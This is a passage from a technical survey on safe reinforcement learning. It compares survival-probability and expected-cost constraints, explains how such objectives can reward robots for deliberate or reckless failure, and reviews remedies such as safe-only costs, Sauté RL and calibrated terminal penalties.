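$$\mathbf 1[N\ge1]\;\le\;N\;\le\;(T+1)\,\mathbf 1[N\ge1].$$

For a clean episode all three expressions are 0. For any other, the left side is 1, the right side is $T+1$, and $N$ is somewhere between them. Averaging over episodes gives

$$1-S\;\le\;C\;\le\;(T+1)(1-S).$$

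The probability of any violation, $1-S$, is at most the expected number of violations, $C$, which is at most $T+1$ times that probability. The first bound follows from Boole's inequality (the union bound), by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The exact relation is $C=(1-S)\,\mathbb E[N\mid N\ge1]$, where $N$ is the number of violations in an episode, so the gap between the two measures depends on the average number of violations in a failed episode.

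In episodes of 100 steps, one policy might leave the safe set for a single step in 5 per cent of episodes, while another might spend all 100 steps outside it in 0.05 per cent of episodes. Both average 0.05 violations per episode, so an expected-cost constraint treats them as equally safe. But the first policy fails in a hundred times as many episodes, and its survival probability is 95 per cent, compared with 99.95 per cent for the second.

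If the first policy's violations fall evenly across the episode, both policies have a violation probability of 0.0005 at every step, so per-step probabilities can't distinguish them. They differ only in whether each policy's violations cluster in the same episodes.

The left-hand inequality implies that if $C\le\delta$, then $S\ge1-\delta$, so a violation budget guarantees a minimum survival probability. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation, because the cost limit also excludes many policies that meet the survival limit. For example, if a walking robot's typical stumble lasts 25 time steps, keeping the expected number of violations below 0.05 means the robot may stumble in only 0.2 per cent of episodes, even though the designer would have accepted 5 per cent.

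Counting only the first violation in each episode removes the slack. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) defines a cost that is 1 at the first violation and 0 at every other step. An episode has at most one first violation, so the probabilities of a first violation at each step add up to exactly $1-S$. A limit on the expected total cost is therefore a survival constraint in additive form, though the state then needs a flag that records whether a violation has already occurred.

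Discounting weakens the guarantee, since a violation late in the episode uses up little of the budget. Mestres and colleagues scale the budget to match the discounted length of the episode and prove that the survival probability is then at least $1-\kappa\delta$, where $\kappa$ is the average of $\gamma^{-t}$ over the steps. For 500 steps and $\gamma=0.99$, $\kappa$ is about 30, so a limit meant to guarantee 99 per cent survival guarantees about 70 per cent. Dividing the budget by $\kappa$ restores the 99 per cent guarantee but makes the constraint even stricter.

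### What the strict budget costs in return

Let $J_{\text{cost}}$ be the best return that any policy can achieve with $C\le\delta$, and $J_{\text{surv}}$ the best with $S\ge1-\delta$. In Theorem 1 of their 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues bound the difference. Their constraint concerns the average share of safe steps; in terms of violation counts, the result is

$$J_{\text{cost}}\;\le\;J_{\text{surv}}\;\le\;J_{\text{cost}}+\lambda\,T\delta,$$

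where $\lambda$ is the optimal multiplier for the strict budget, or roughly the extra return that one more expected violation would buy.

The first inequality holds because every policy within the strict budget also satisfies the survival constraint. For the second, a policy with survival probability of at least $1-\delta$ has at most $(T+1)\delta$ expected violations, so its return can't exceed the best return under a budget of that size. This budget is $T\delta$ larger than the strict one, and each additional unit raises the best return by at most $\lambda$ because extra budget has diminishing returns. With 100 steps, $\delta=0.05$ and a multiplier of 2 points per violation, the best return under the strict budget is at most 9.9 points below the best return under the survival constraint.

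The diminishing returns depend on the assumption that the policy class can represent any policy. Chen and colleagues note that for a class that comes close, such as a large neural network, the upper bound holds with an added error that shrinks as the class grows. The theorem also compares the best possible policies, and gradient training may find neither.

At $\delta=0$ the two problems coincide. For small positive $\delta$, the bound may not be small, because $\lambda$ can rise as the limit tightens. Chen and colleagues found that the bound shrank at higher safety levels in a navigation task with a flexible policy class, but showed no clear trend in a second navigation task with a more restricted class.

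The survival constraint's advantage is partly true by definition. Among policies with a given survival probability, the one that maximises return subject to that probability earns at least as much return as any other. The same holds for the expected-cost constraint among policies with a given violation count. Measuring safety by the share of episodes without violations therefore gives training on survival a built-in advantage, but whether training achieves it still has to be tested.

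### The 2023 tests

In the navigation tasks, Chen and colleagues trained policies with a range of fixed weights on safety and evaluated them over 500 episodes. At the same level of survival, the survival objective generally gave a higher return than the cumulative one.

They then used Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a spacecraft fires its thrusters to land on a pad. They added a rule that its speed must stay below 0.9 throughout and set a survival target of 95 per cent. They trained each method ten times and evaluated each run over 200 episodes. Average survival was 84.3 per cent without a constraint and 89.0 per cent with a cumulative constraint. Of the two survival gradients, SPG-REINFORCE reached 93.3 per cent and SPG-Actor-Critic reached 95.3 per cent. SPG-REINFORCE earned about the same return as the cumulative method, while SPG-Actor-Critic came close to the unconstrained return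 and varied least between runs.

The policies trained with the cumulative method evidently exceeded the budget of 0.05 expected violations, because their survival rate was 89.0 per cent and Boole's inequality guarantees at least 95 per cent within that budget. The experiment therefore shows which method came closer to the target in practice, but not how much return a policy would lose by keeping to the strict budget.

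The last test used two navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a simulator for safe reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues ran each method ten times and evaluated every final policy five times. The unconstrained method was DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, and the cumulative method added a multiplier to it.

| Task | Constraint | Return | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | None | 14.79 ± 5.15 | 80.59 ± 14.00 |
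| PointGoal1 | Cumulative | 5.63 ± 5.90 | 89.39 ± 14.43 |
| PointGoal1 | Survival (SPG-Actor-Critic) | 6.76 ± 6.08 | 94.30 ± 5.34 |
| CarGoal1 | None | 17.65 ± 2.93 | 79.88 ± 39.94 |
| CarGoal1 | Cumulative | 7.85 ± 7.42 | 89.38 ± 29.81 |
| CarGoal1 | Survival (SPG-Actor-Critic) | 14.62 ± 2.32 | 99.06 ± 2.02 |

The survival method has better averages in both tasks, but on PointGoal1 the difference in return is small relative to the spread. On CarGoal1, the cumulative method's safety of 89.38 ± 29.81 is almost exactly what one run at zero and nine runs above 99 per cent would give. If that is what happened, the two methods were about equally safe in most runs, and the survival method's advantage was avoiding a complete failure. Avoiding such failures is valuable, but ten runs are too few to estimate how often they occur.

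### What the 2026 comparisons add

Newer experiments show larger differences, though they rarely isolate the effect of the objective. Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to squat without dropping below a height limit, using five random seeds per method, and measured the share of episodes with at least one violation. Their algorithm was safer than a standard multiplier method at very similar performance, and it was both safer and better performing than constrained policy optimization (CPO). All three algorithms limited an expected cumulative cost, so the differences came from how they enforced that limit.

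Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, changed the safety measure as well. They grade each step with a number $u_t$, which is 0 for a safe state and approaches 1 for a severe violation, and train on

$$F=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,u_t\prod_{j<t}(1-u_j)\Big].$$

If every violation scores 1, the product removes every violation after the first, and $F$ becomes the expected value of $\gamma^{N_1}$, where $N_1$ is the step of the first violation. If the scores are very small, the product stays close to 1, and $F$ behaves like discounted cumulative cost. Between those extremes, a second violation still counts, but for less than the first. For example, two successive violations that each score 0.5 contribute 0.5 and then 0.25 before discounting.

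The method had the lowest violation rate on three of four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a newer simulator of the same kind, and nearly the lowest on the fourth, with five seeds per task. On CarGoal, it had violations in 0.48 per cent of episodes, against 48.47 per cent for a multiplier method with an expected-cost constraint, and a higher return (28.61 against 25.75). On RacecarGoal, it had a lower violation rate than CPO (4.49 against 26.12 per cent) but also a lower return (13.86 against 17.70).

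These numbers are weaker evidence for survival objectives than they appear. A method with an expected-cost budget is allowed some violations, so it can have them in a high share of episodes without breaking its constraint. Hao and colleagues also changed how training combines the reward and safety gradients. PCRPO, an earlier method that handles conflicts between the gradients in a similar way, had violations in 11.88 per cent of CarGoal episodes, far fewer than the multiplier method. A survival-type signal can help a great deal, but it doesn't make an algorithm safe by itself. Feasible region iteration, which learns from the strict first-violation measure, did well on PointGoal but had violations in 83.55 per cent of RacecarGoal episodes.

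### Limits on single steps

The survey by Wachi and colleagues includes both constraints among its seven formulations. The table restates all seven, with $c_t$ now standing for any cost between 0 and 1, and adds an example for a delivery robot.

| What the limit covers | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb E[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t]\le d$ | Average energy per delivery |
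| Expected time in unsafe states | The same, with $c_t=1$ in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere | Average time spent on the road |
| Probability of any violation | $1-S\le\delta$ | Chance of hitting anybody |
| Expected cost at each step | $\mathbb E[c_t]\le d_t$ for every $t$ | Average noise, with a lower limit late in the trip |
| Total cost in every episode | $\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\le d$ with probability 1 | Battery charge |
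| Cost at every step, fixed limit | $c_t\le d$ with probability 1 | A top speed |
| Cost at every step, changing limit | $c_t\le d_t$ with probability 1 | A speed limit that varies along the route |

They advise choosing by the level of safety the problem demands. The last three rows usually give safer behaviour and less reward, because they allow no exceptions. The first and fifth rows are more convenient in practice, because in 2024 most algorithms in the widely used open-source packages addressed one of them, and few could handle a survival constraint directly.

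A total budget can also be expressed as a series of step limits, because without a discount, an episode stays within its budget exactly when each step's cost is no larger than the remaining budget. If the budget is 3 and the agent has used 2, the next step may cost at most 1. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea while the agent is running. It sets a threshold for each step from the remaining budget, remaining time and context, and replaces any proposed action that would exceed it. This addresses a weakness of the expected-cost constraint, under which a policy can stay within its budget on average and still take an isolated dangerous action.

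Limits on the risk at each step can also replace a survival constraint. If the violation probability at each of 500 steps is at most 0.0001, Boole's inequality guarantees a survival probability of at least 95 per cent. But splitting the allowed risk equally wastes much of it, because the robot needs hardly any on an empty pavement and could use more at a busy crossing. Cordiano and colleagues cite methods that repeatedly reallocate the risk between steps to recover some of this loss.

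### How long an episode should last

A survival probability means little without a stated length of time, because any constant hazard drives it toward zero as the episode grows longer. A robot that acts 50 times a second with a hazard of 0.0001 per step is more likely than not to have failed within two minutes and 20 seconds. An expected violation count grows without limit as the episode lengthens, but dividing it by time gives a stable rate per hour.

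Cordiano and colleagues work out when an unlimited horizon makes sense. The probabilities of a first violation at each step must shrink fast enough that their sum stays within the allowed risk. If they start at 0.01 and halve at each step, they add up to 0.02, and the system stays safe forever with probability 0.98. This can happen in a system that settles toward a safe resting point while its disturbances fade over time or shrink as it nears that point. A delivery robot that keeps meeting new pedestrians doesn't settle like this, so its designers need an episode that ends.

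The natural horizon is the length of the task that the safety promise should cover, such as one delivery. Shorter training episodes are convenient, but their survival probabilities are easy to misread. The humanoid episodes of Mestres and colleagues lasted ten seconds. If each such episode were free of violations with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a 20-minute walk would be free of violations only about 30 per cent of the time. A fixed horizon also ignores what happens afterwards, so a robot that stops in the middle of a driveway at step $T$ counts as having survived. One way to reduce this problem is to use a sliding window, which applies the requirement to every stretch of a given length.

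The episode can also end at random, with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step. A first violation at step $N_1$ then happens before the end with probability $\gamma^{N_1}$, so the strict version of the measure $F$ that Hao and colleagues use is the probability of a violation during an episode of random length. With $\gamma=0.99$, the average episode is 100 steps, or two seconds for the humanoid, which is far too short for a delivery. In the stochastic decision horizons of Milosevic and colleagues, the chance of stopping depends on the violations.

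For a robot with a destination, it is more natural to end the episode on arrival. A reach-avoid constraint requires the agent to reach a target set before it enters an unsafe set, with probability at least $p$. If $H$ is the first step at which the agent is in the target set, the condition is

$$\mathbb P\big(H<\infty\ \text{and}\ s_t\in\mathcal S_{\text{safe}}\text{ for every }t\le H\big)\ge p.$$

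The robot that never leaves the depot can't meet this condition. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) uses a version with a deadline. It notes that plain survival is a special case in which the target is the safe set and the agent has to be in it at the final time.

Pan and colleagues minimise cumulative cost subject to a reach-avoid constraint. In their example, a warehouse vehicle must reach a loading dock without hitting workers while using as little battery as possible. They learn a discounted value that gives a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability, but discounting makes the bound very pessimistic for long trips. With $\gamma=0.99$, a vehicle that always arrives safely after 200 steps gets a bound of only about 0.13. They therefore divide the learned value by an estimate of the average of $\gamma^H$ over successful runs. The result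 guides training better but is no longer a guaranteed bound.

They also varied $p$ for a simulated one-legged hopper with noisy actions. At $p=0$ the hopper learned to stay almost still, which kept the cost low, but it rarely reached the target. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost, while values from 0.8 to 1 raised the cost sharply and improved the success rate only slightly. In their main experiments they set $p$ to 0.5, and the hopper reached its target about 94 per cent of the time.

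## What the policy learns to do after a violation

A survival constraint of 95 per cent accepts that one episode in twenty may fail, and the agent still has to act for the rest of those episodes. By then it has lost the survival bonus of $\lambda$ for good. From step $t$ onward, the parts of the two Lagrangians that still depend on its actions are

$$\underbrace{\sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k}_{\text{survival}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k-\lambda\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}c_k}_{\text{expected cost}}.$$

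Consider the robot with two driveways again, but suppose the first is so busy that even waiting there ends in a collision half the time. Each wait reduces the reward by one point, and $\lambda=50$. Under either objective, the best policy waits at the first driveway. If the robot gets past without a collision, it also waits at the second, because crossing without waiting would gain one point but lose 25 on average.

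After a collision at the first driveway, crossing the second at once still incurs an average violation penalty of 25 points, so a robot trained with that penalty waits. The survival term adds no penalty for a second collision, so a robot trained with it that can see the failure flag crosses at once to save the point it would lose by waiting, and hits someone half the time. Both policies have a survival probability of 0.5, but the one trained for survival averages 0.75 collisions per delivery instead of 0.5 and earns half a point more reward on average.

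### What an optimal policy looks like

More training would not remove this behaviour. Schmid and colleagues proved in 2023 that an optimal policy under a survival constraint generally needs the failure flag, and that mixing two deterministic policies is enough to produce an optimal policy. They minimise a cost, such as energy, which is the same as maximising its negative.

The argument first fixes the multiplier. With the flag in the state, optimizing the Lagrangian is then an ordinary Markov decision problem, so some deterministic policy is optimal, with one action for each combination of state, flag and time step. Each policy can be plotted as a point by its expected cost and survival probability. An agent that tosses a weighted coin before the episode to choose between two policies, then follows the chosen one throughout, achieves a weighted average of their points. Mixing policies this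 way therefore makes the set of achievable points convex. The point with the lowest expected cost at the required survival probability lies on the boundary of this set, either at a single deterministic policy or on the line between two.

Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, give the weight of the coin. At the right multiplier, let $S_{\text{safe}}$ and $S_{\text{cheap}}$ be the survival probabilities of the safest and the cheapest optimal policies. If the cheapest one falls short of the requirement, the agent should choose the safest with probability

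$$\eta=\frac{(1-\delta)-S_{\text{cheap}}}{S_{\text{safe}}-S_{\text{cheap}}}.$$

In one simulation, a vehicle had to reach a target within 15 steps with probability 0.6. The safest optimal policy succeeded 64.04 per cent of the time at a cost of 13.57, and the cheapest 51.72 per cent of the time at 10.45. The formula gives $\eta\approx0.67$, and the mixture succeeds exactly 60 per cent of the time at a cost of 12.55. A third of the episodes thus begin under a policy that misses the requirement. (These figures come from a coarse grid. In the continuous simulation, the mixture succeeded 55.8 per cent of the time.)

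In 2023, Schmid and colleagues called such policies "controversial" for many applications, because the agent may also violate the constraint on purpose. Suppose that no violation has occurred yet, but staying safe has become difficult. Careful behaviour would earn a further return of $W$ and survive with probability $q$, while ignoring safety would earn $F$ and certainly fail. The Lagrangian favours failure whenever

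$$F>W+\lambda q.$$

With $\lambda=50$ and $q=0.1$, being careful is worth only five points, so an agent that can save six points by failing will do so. Partly trained agents also break rules for short-term reward, but they usually stop as they learn. Here, the optimal policy itself fails deliberately, which the 2024 paper calls "hedonistic".

They compared their policies with those from an earlier method by Ono and colleagues, which penalizes every unsafe step. In one task, a simulated vehicle had to stay near a central point while keeping out of a restricted area with probability 0.9. A vehicle that strayed into the area left as fast as possible under the per-step penalty but carried on through under their one-time penalty, which reduced the average cost from 7,580 to 7,260 at the same level of safety.

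Their fishery example is less favourable to per-step penalties. The aim is to catch as much as possible over 100 steps while keeping the stock above 13 units with probability 0.75. Below that level, the stock almost never recovers, even if fishing stops. With the one-time penalty, the policy fishes harder early on and takes whatever remains when a collapse looks likely. With the per-step penalty, it protects the stock until near the end and then overfishes it to collapse, because few steps remain in which to incur the penalty. The catch was 130.13 units with the one-time penalty and 121.69 with the per-step penalty.

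A per-step penalty can even favour the policy that fails more often. Suppose one policy fails at the first of three steps with probability 0.1 and then stays unsafe, while another fails only at the last step, with probability 0.2. Their expected penalties are $0.3\lambda$ and $0.2\lambda$. If their expected rewards are otherwise equal, the penalty favours the second, less safe policy, however large $\lambda$ is.

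### When the policy cannot see the flag

A neural network that receives only the robot's current observations has to use the same $q_2$ at the second driveway whether or not the robot has already hit someone. Crossing at once saves a point in every episode, but it loses an average of 25 points in episodes without an earlier collision. The best single choice is therefore to wait if more than 4 per cent of episodes reach the second driveway without a collision. With the busy first driveway, half of the episodes do, so the robot waits even after a collision, although the objective does not penalise a second one.

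Below 4 per cent, which is plausible early in training, the effect reverses because the reward from failed episodes dominates. The robot then learns to cross at once in the remaining clean episodes too.

Hiding the flag is not a dependable safeguard, because other observations can reveal the failure. A robot that has hit someone is probably late or off its route, and a person may be lying in front of it. A network can learn to associate those signs with episodes in which caution no longer improves the objective.

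Requiring the policy to depend only on the current state also rules out some good policies. Cordiano and colleagues note that a policy meeting a survival constraint generally has to depend on the history. If rewards are discounted and survival is not, the best policy may also depend on the time step, because taking the same risk later brings less discounted reward.

The same problem arises when an agent fails only after using up a safety budget. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot with two routes through a hazardous area. Each route stays within the budget, but the routes cross, and a robot that switches at the crossing exceeds the budget. Adding the remaining budget to the state distinguishes the two routes at the crossing, where the robot's position is the same on both.

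The same group had trained a policy to balance a simulated double pendulum without showing it how much budget remained, in the paper that introduced their method, *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022). The policy left part of the budget unused and performed much worse at the task. Hiding the budget did little harm on a simpler pendulum task, because all the test episodes started from nearly the same position and so had spent similar amounts at any given time.

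Showing the policy its remaining budget may help even when the limit applies only to average cost. In one paper on safety states, a standard policy gradient method with a Lagrange multiplier had trouble converging on the pendulum task, but it stayed within the limit almost throughout once the policy could see the budget. In principle, a policy doesn't need this information to satisfy an expected-cost constraint, so it probably helps by making learning easier, since the agent can see at every step how close it is to the limit. The comparison used only three random seeds and default settings.

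### Failing on purpose to save money

The 2026 paper by Schmid and colleagues illustrates deliberate failure with a single decision. The agent can give up, which has a cost of 0 and always ends in an unsafe state, or it can try, which has a cost of 1 and ends safely half the time. The policy must end safely with probability at least 0.25. An agent that tries with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $p$ and ends safely with probability $p/2$, so the optimal policy sets $p=0.5$ and gives up in half of all episodes. An agent that always tried would succeed twice as often, and each successful episode would still have a cost of 1.

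They found the same pattern with a simulated delivery robot that had to reach its target with probability 0.6 while using little battery power. Under the standard formulation, the robot sometimes gave up near the start and otherwise took a long, safe route. Giving up uses almost no power, while a risky shortcut saves only part of the power needed for the journey, so the robot used its permitted failures to give up. Its successful deliveries had an average battery use of 21.8 over 1,000 simulations. A policy that minimised battery use on successful deliveries alone took more risks and reduced this average to 19.7.

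Failure in this task includes not arriving, so a robot can fail by staying near the depot, without injuring anyone. The simulation therefore shows the incentive in a mild form, but the same incentive would exist if the easiest way to fail were to drive through a crowd.

Their remedy is to leave the cost of failed episodes out of the objective. Each episode receives a weight $a$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies both its cost and its contribution to safety:

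$$\min\;\mathbb E[a\cdot\text{cost}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E[a\,Z]\ge1-\delta.$$

Failed episodes get a weight of 0. The optimal weight is also 0 for safe episodes whose cost exceeds a threshold set by the multiplier, so the agent gains nothing by making them fail. If every safe episode had a weight of 1, the agent could improve its score by making its highest-cost episodes fail.

In the one-decision example, an agent that always tries can meet the requirement by giving each success a weight of one half, which makes its weighted cost 0.25. An agent that gives up half the time needs a weight of 1 and has the same weighted cost. Deliberate failure no longer lowers the weighted cost, but it is still tied for the optimum. Schmid and colleagues propose a second optimisation to select the safest of the tied solutions. As formulated, this step also counts only the weighted episodes,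 so it would not separate the two policies here. They found no measurable ties in their longer simulations.

Those simulations covered four obstacle layouts, each with a required success probability of 0.6. The table gives average costs over 1,000 runs. The standard policies and the first set of safe-only policies come from dynamic programming, and those in the last column of each group come from reinforcement learning (RL).

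| Layout | Successful runs: standard | Safe-only | Safe-only, RL | All runs: standard | Safe-only | Safe-only, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 15.30 | 9.84 | 12.53 | 12.49 |
| Simple with a slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 16.30 | 9.46 | 11.39 | 14.62 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 14.45 | 8.47 | 10.16 | 12.15 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 9.31 | 5.85 | 5.93 | 7.93 |

With dynamic programming, the remedy lowered the cost of successful runs by between 1 and 24 per cent. It raised the cost over all runs by as much as 27 per cent, because the robot now keeps trying in runs that end in failure. Failed runs cost less than 1 on average under the standard policies and between 4 and 7 under the new ones. An operator who pays for the battery on every run might reasonably prefer the standard policies.

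The remedy lets the operator trade risk against cost. Under the standard formulation, allowing more failures left the cost of successful runs unchanged and only increased the number of runs that stayed near the start. With the remedy, in a layout where a narrow slit offered a shortcut, raising the multiplier from 14 to 20 increased the success rate from 46 to 96 per cent. The cost of successful runs rose from 12.4 to 17.0 as the robot switched to the longer route.

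The remedy also makes the problem harder to solve, because the state has to record the cost so far. On a grid of 2,500 positions, each position needed 225 states, one for each cost level. Dynamic programming still took less than two minutes for each value of the multiplier, but its computing time grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which rules it out for most real robots.

Reinforcement learning handles large state spaces better, but here it took 91 to 132 minutes per layout, and its successful runs had a higher cost in three of the four layouts. In the second layout it never learned to use the slit. Schmid and colleagues suspect their training schedule, which starts with a policy that is as safe as possible and then relaxes it. They chose that schedule because the safety reward arrives only at the end of an episode, which makes learning from scratch slow or unstable.

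Schmid and colleagues accept deliberate failure where violations are reversible. If a building can become a little too warm without lasting harm, the controller can save energy on some days and still meet the constraint on the agreed share of them. They argue that an airline, by contrast, shouldn't count the fuel a crashed aircraft no longer burns as a saving. Their 2023 paper had given another condition for the standard formulation, that the constraint stops mattering after the first violation. A delivery robot doesn't meet this condition, because it can still endanger other people on the pavement after its first violation.

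### Changing the incentives after failure

For agents that collect rewards, the counterpart of safe-only costs is to count only surviving reward, meaning the reward earned before the first violation:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} Z_t\,r_t\Big].$$

A robot that has hit someone then earns nothing more by finishing its delivery. Every action is now worth zero, so it has no reason to either hurry across the second driveway or wait. This is less of a problem if the policy can't see the flag. Only clean episodes then shape its behaviour at the second driveway, so it learns to wait there however rare they are, and it does the same after a collision.

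Milosevic and colleagues' decision horizons use a running product that is a graded version of this idea. On Safety Gymnasium, both of their algorithms had much lower violation costs than an unconstrained method and kept competitive rewards, though one varied considerably between seeds. Their theory assumes that rewards are never negative. If each step has a negative reward, an early violation cancels the remaining penalties, and the agent again gains by failing.

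Sauté RL avoids that escape by making the rest of a failed episode expensive. As in the algorithm of Lu and Yi, the policy sees the remaining budget $z_t$, which starts at $d$ and falls with each safety cost: $z_{t+1}=z_t-c_t$. The reward becomes

$$\tilde r_t=\begin{cases}r_t & \text{if } z_t\ge0,\\ -n & \text{if } z_t<0,\end{cases}$$

where $n$ is a large constant. The change affects only the environment, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it. Sootla and colleagues also trained a single policy on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, and it could then follow whichever budget they set at the start of an episode.

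As $n$ grows, the problem approaches one in which no episode may exceed the budget, which is stricter than a survival constraint. On the pendulum task, all test episodes of the Sauté policies stayed within budget, while methods that limited the average cost had some episodes that exceeded it. On Safety Gym, a few Sauté episodes still went over. Raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes that exceeded the budget, but values of 10,000 and above increased it again, probably for numerical reasons.

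Sauté RL strongly discourages the agent from running out of budget, but once the budget is gone, every action receives the same reward, $-n$. As with surviving reward, the objective doesn't determine how the agent behaves after failure. Ending training episodes at the first violation also leaves this behaviour undetermined, because the agent gets no training on what to do afterwards.

Adding a per-step cost with its own weight $\mu$ fills that gap. The objective becomes $J+\lambda S-\mu C$, and after a violation the agent still maximises $r_t-\mu c_t$. At the second driveway, crossing at once saves one point and causes a collision half the time, so any $\mu$ above 2 makes the robot wait. The survival term also weakens the incentive that ruined the fishery, since a first violation at the last step now incurs a penalty of $\lambda+\mu$ instead of $\mu$. The combination can still favour deliberate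 failure when survival is unlikely and acting safely sacrifices a lot of reward, so it corrects recklessness better than it corrects giving up.

The remaining option is to take the decision away from the task policy. *Physical AI* (2026) describes Recovery RL, in which one policy pursues the reward and a separate recovery policy takes over when the predicted risk of a violation becomes high. The method learns which states are risky from previously collected data. The failure flag could trigger the same switch, handing control to a policy trained only to prevent further harm or to a rule that stops the motors. Stopping suits a delivery robot better than an aircraft or a walking humanoid, which would need a recovery policy trained on data from failed episodes. In the Arizona accident, the stopping rule would have prevented the second reversal if the robot's sensors had registered the first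 contact.

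## Encoding survival through termination, penalties and reward offsets

Standard reinforcement learning software uses a reward at each step and a signal that the episode has ended, with no separate setting for survival probability. Engineers can use those two inputs to encourage survival. They can end the episode at the first violation, or let the simulation continue and stop only the reward. They can also add a penalty for failing, or reward the agent for every step it survives. All of these are simple to program, but under some combinations the agent gets the highest return by failing early.

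### Terminal penalties and discounts

Suppose the agent pays a single penalty $K$ at its first violation and nothing for later ones. It pays with probability $1-S$, so the objective is

$$J-K(1-S)=J+KS-K.$$

The penalty is linear in survival probability, and $K$ plays the same role as the multiplier $\lambda$ in the survival Lagrangian. The training program can use the failure flag to impose the penalty only once, and the ordinary policy gradient then applies.

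Ending the episode at the violation has the same effect on the penalty, but the agent also loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. $J$ therefore becomes the surviving reward from the previous section, except for the reward at the violating step.

A discount factor $\gamma$ works like a constant probability of surviving each step, as in the random-length episodes described earlier. If violations also end the episode, with hazard $h_t$ at step $t$, the probability of continuing past that step falls to $\gamma(1-h_t)$.

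Discounting also shrinks the penalty. At $\gamma=0.99$, a penalty 200 steps away has only 13 per cent of its nominal weight. The penalty term then depends on the probability of failing before a random end time rather than on $S$ itself, as in the strict version of Hao and colleagues' measure.

### Why the sign of the reward matters

Suppose the agent receives a reward of $-1$ at every step, perhaps for energy use, and a full episode lasts 100 steps. An agent that finishes safely has a return of $-100$. If the agent fails at step 1 and the episode ends there, its return is $-1$. Without a penalty for failure, the best policy is to crash immediately. The penalty must exceed 99 to make finishing safely the better choice, so an agent trained with a penalty of 50 would still learn to crash, even though 50 seems severe next to a reward of $-1$ per step.

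If every step earns 1 instead, failing at step 1 gives a return of 1 and finishing gives 100. That failure therefore lowers the return by 99, even without a penalty.

The two tasks differ only by a constant of 2 per step. In an episode of fixed length, such a constant adds the same amount to every return and has no effect on the best policy. With termination, the agent collects the constant only while the episode is running. An offset of $b$ per step therefore adds

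$$b\sum_t \mathbb P(\text{the episode is still running at step }t)$$

to the objective. This rewards survival to every intermediate time as well as to the end, so it penalises early failures more than late ones. Consider a policy that fails at step 1 in 10 per cent of episodes and another that fails at step 99 in 30 per cent. At 1 point per step, the early failures cost 9.9 points on average and the late ones cost 0.3, so the offset favours the policy that fails three times as often. Adding a terminal penalty above 48 reverses the order.

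In some tasks the offset is the entire reward. In CartPole, a standard exercise, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole and earns more the longer it avoids tipping the pole or running off the track. Moazami and Doerschuk (2020), in *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use it as an example where maximising return and surviving are the same goal. Their agent learns which states tend to come shortly before a failure, then chooses the action whose predicted next state looks least dangerous. It learned the task in far fewer steps than standard methods, without learning to predict reward.

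Walking benchmarks often include a similar reward, called an alive bonus. The bonus can make safety methods harder to compare, because even an agent trained without a safety term gets more reward by staying upright. For this reason, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) removed it from three simulated locomotion tasks.

### How large the penalty has to be

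In the 100-step example, the agent could fail immediately, but more often the violation comes some time after the fatal mistake. Thomas and colleagues describe a car that hasn't yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and too fast to stop. They call such a state irrecoverable and assume that a violation follows within $H$ steps whatever the agent does. In their construction, an agent that commits a violation stays in the unsafe state forever and receives a penalty of $C$ at every step. The world is deterministic, and rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$.

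After a fatal mistake, the agent can earn at most $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then pays $C$ forever. An agent that stays safe earns at least $r_{\min}$ forever. Multiplying both totals by $1-\gamma$ shows that the mistake is certain to be the worse choice if

$$r_{\min}>(1-\gamma^{H})\,r_{\max}-\gamma^{H}C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}.$$

Paying $C$ at every step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of $C/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the formula gives these thresholds for the single penalty:

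| Steps from mistake to violation | Rewards between 0 and 1 | Rewards between −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 111 |
| 100 | 173 | 273 |
| 300 | 1,939 | 2,039 |

Lowering all the rewards by 1 raises the threshold by 100, the discounted sum of losing one point per step forever. A longer delay can raise the threshold much more.

Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm around this formula that learns a model of the world, trains on ten-step runs generated by that model, and sets $C$ from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. On four simulated robots, with five random seeds each, it performed as well as or better than methods without a learned model and had far fewer violations. When they set $C$ by hand, larger values led to fewer violations but slower progress on the task.

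Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, study a single penalty at the moment of failure. They prove that, in a deterministic system where unavoidable failures happen within a bounded time, some finite penalty is enough, as is any larger one. Their threshold for the penalty grows exponentially with the time to failure.

They illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses one point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, which takes five units from the open edge. If it drives off the edge, it gains one point per unit of time while falling and then breaks. If discounting cuts the value of a reward by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time, their formula requires a penalty of more than 4.4 for a fall lasting one unit, 39 for three units and 295 for five. A longer fall gives the robot more time to collect reward and delays the penalty. They conclude that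 designers should penalise the earliest point at which failure becomes unavoidable, which here means leaving the shelf, not hitting the ground.

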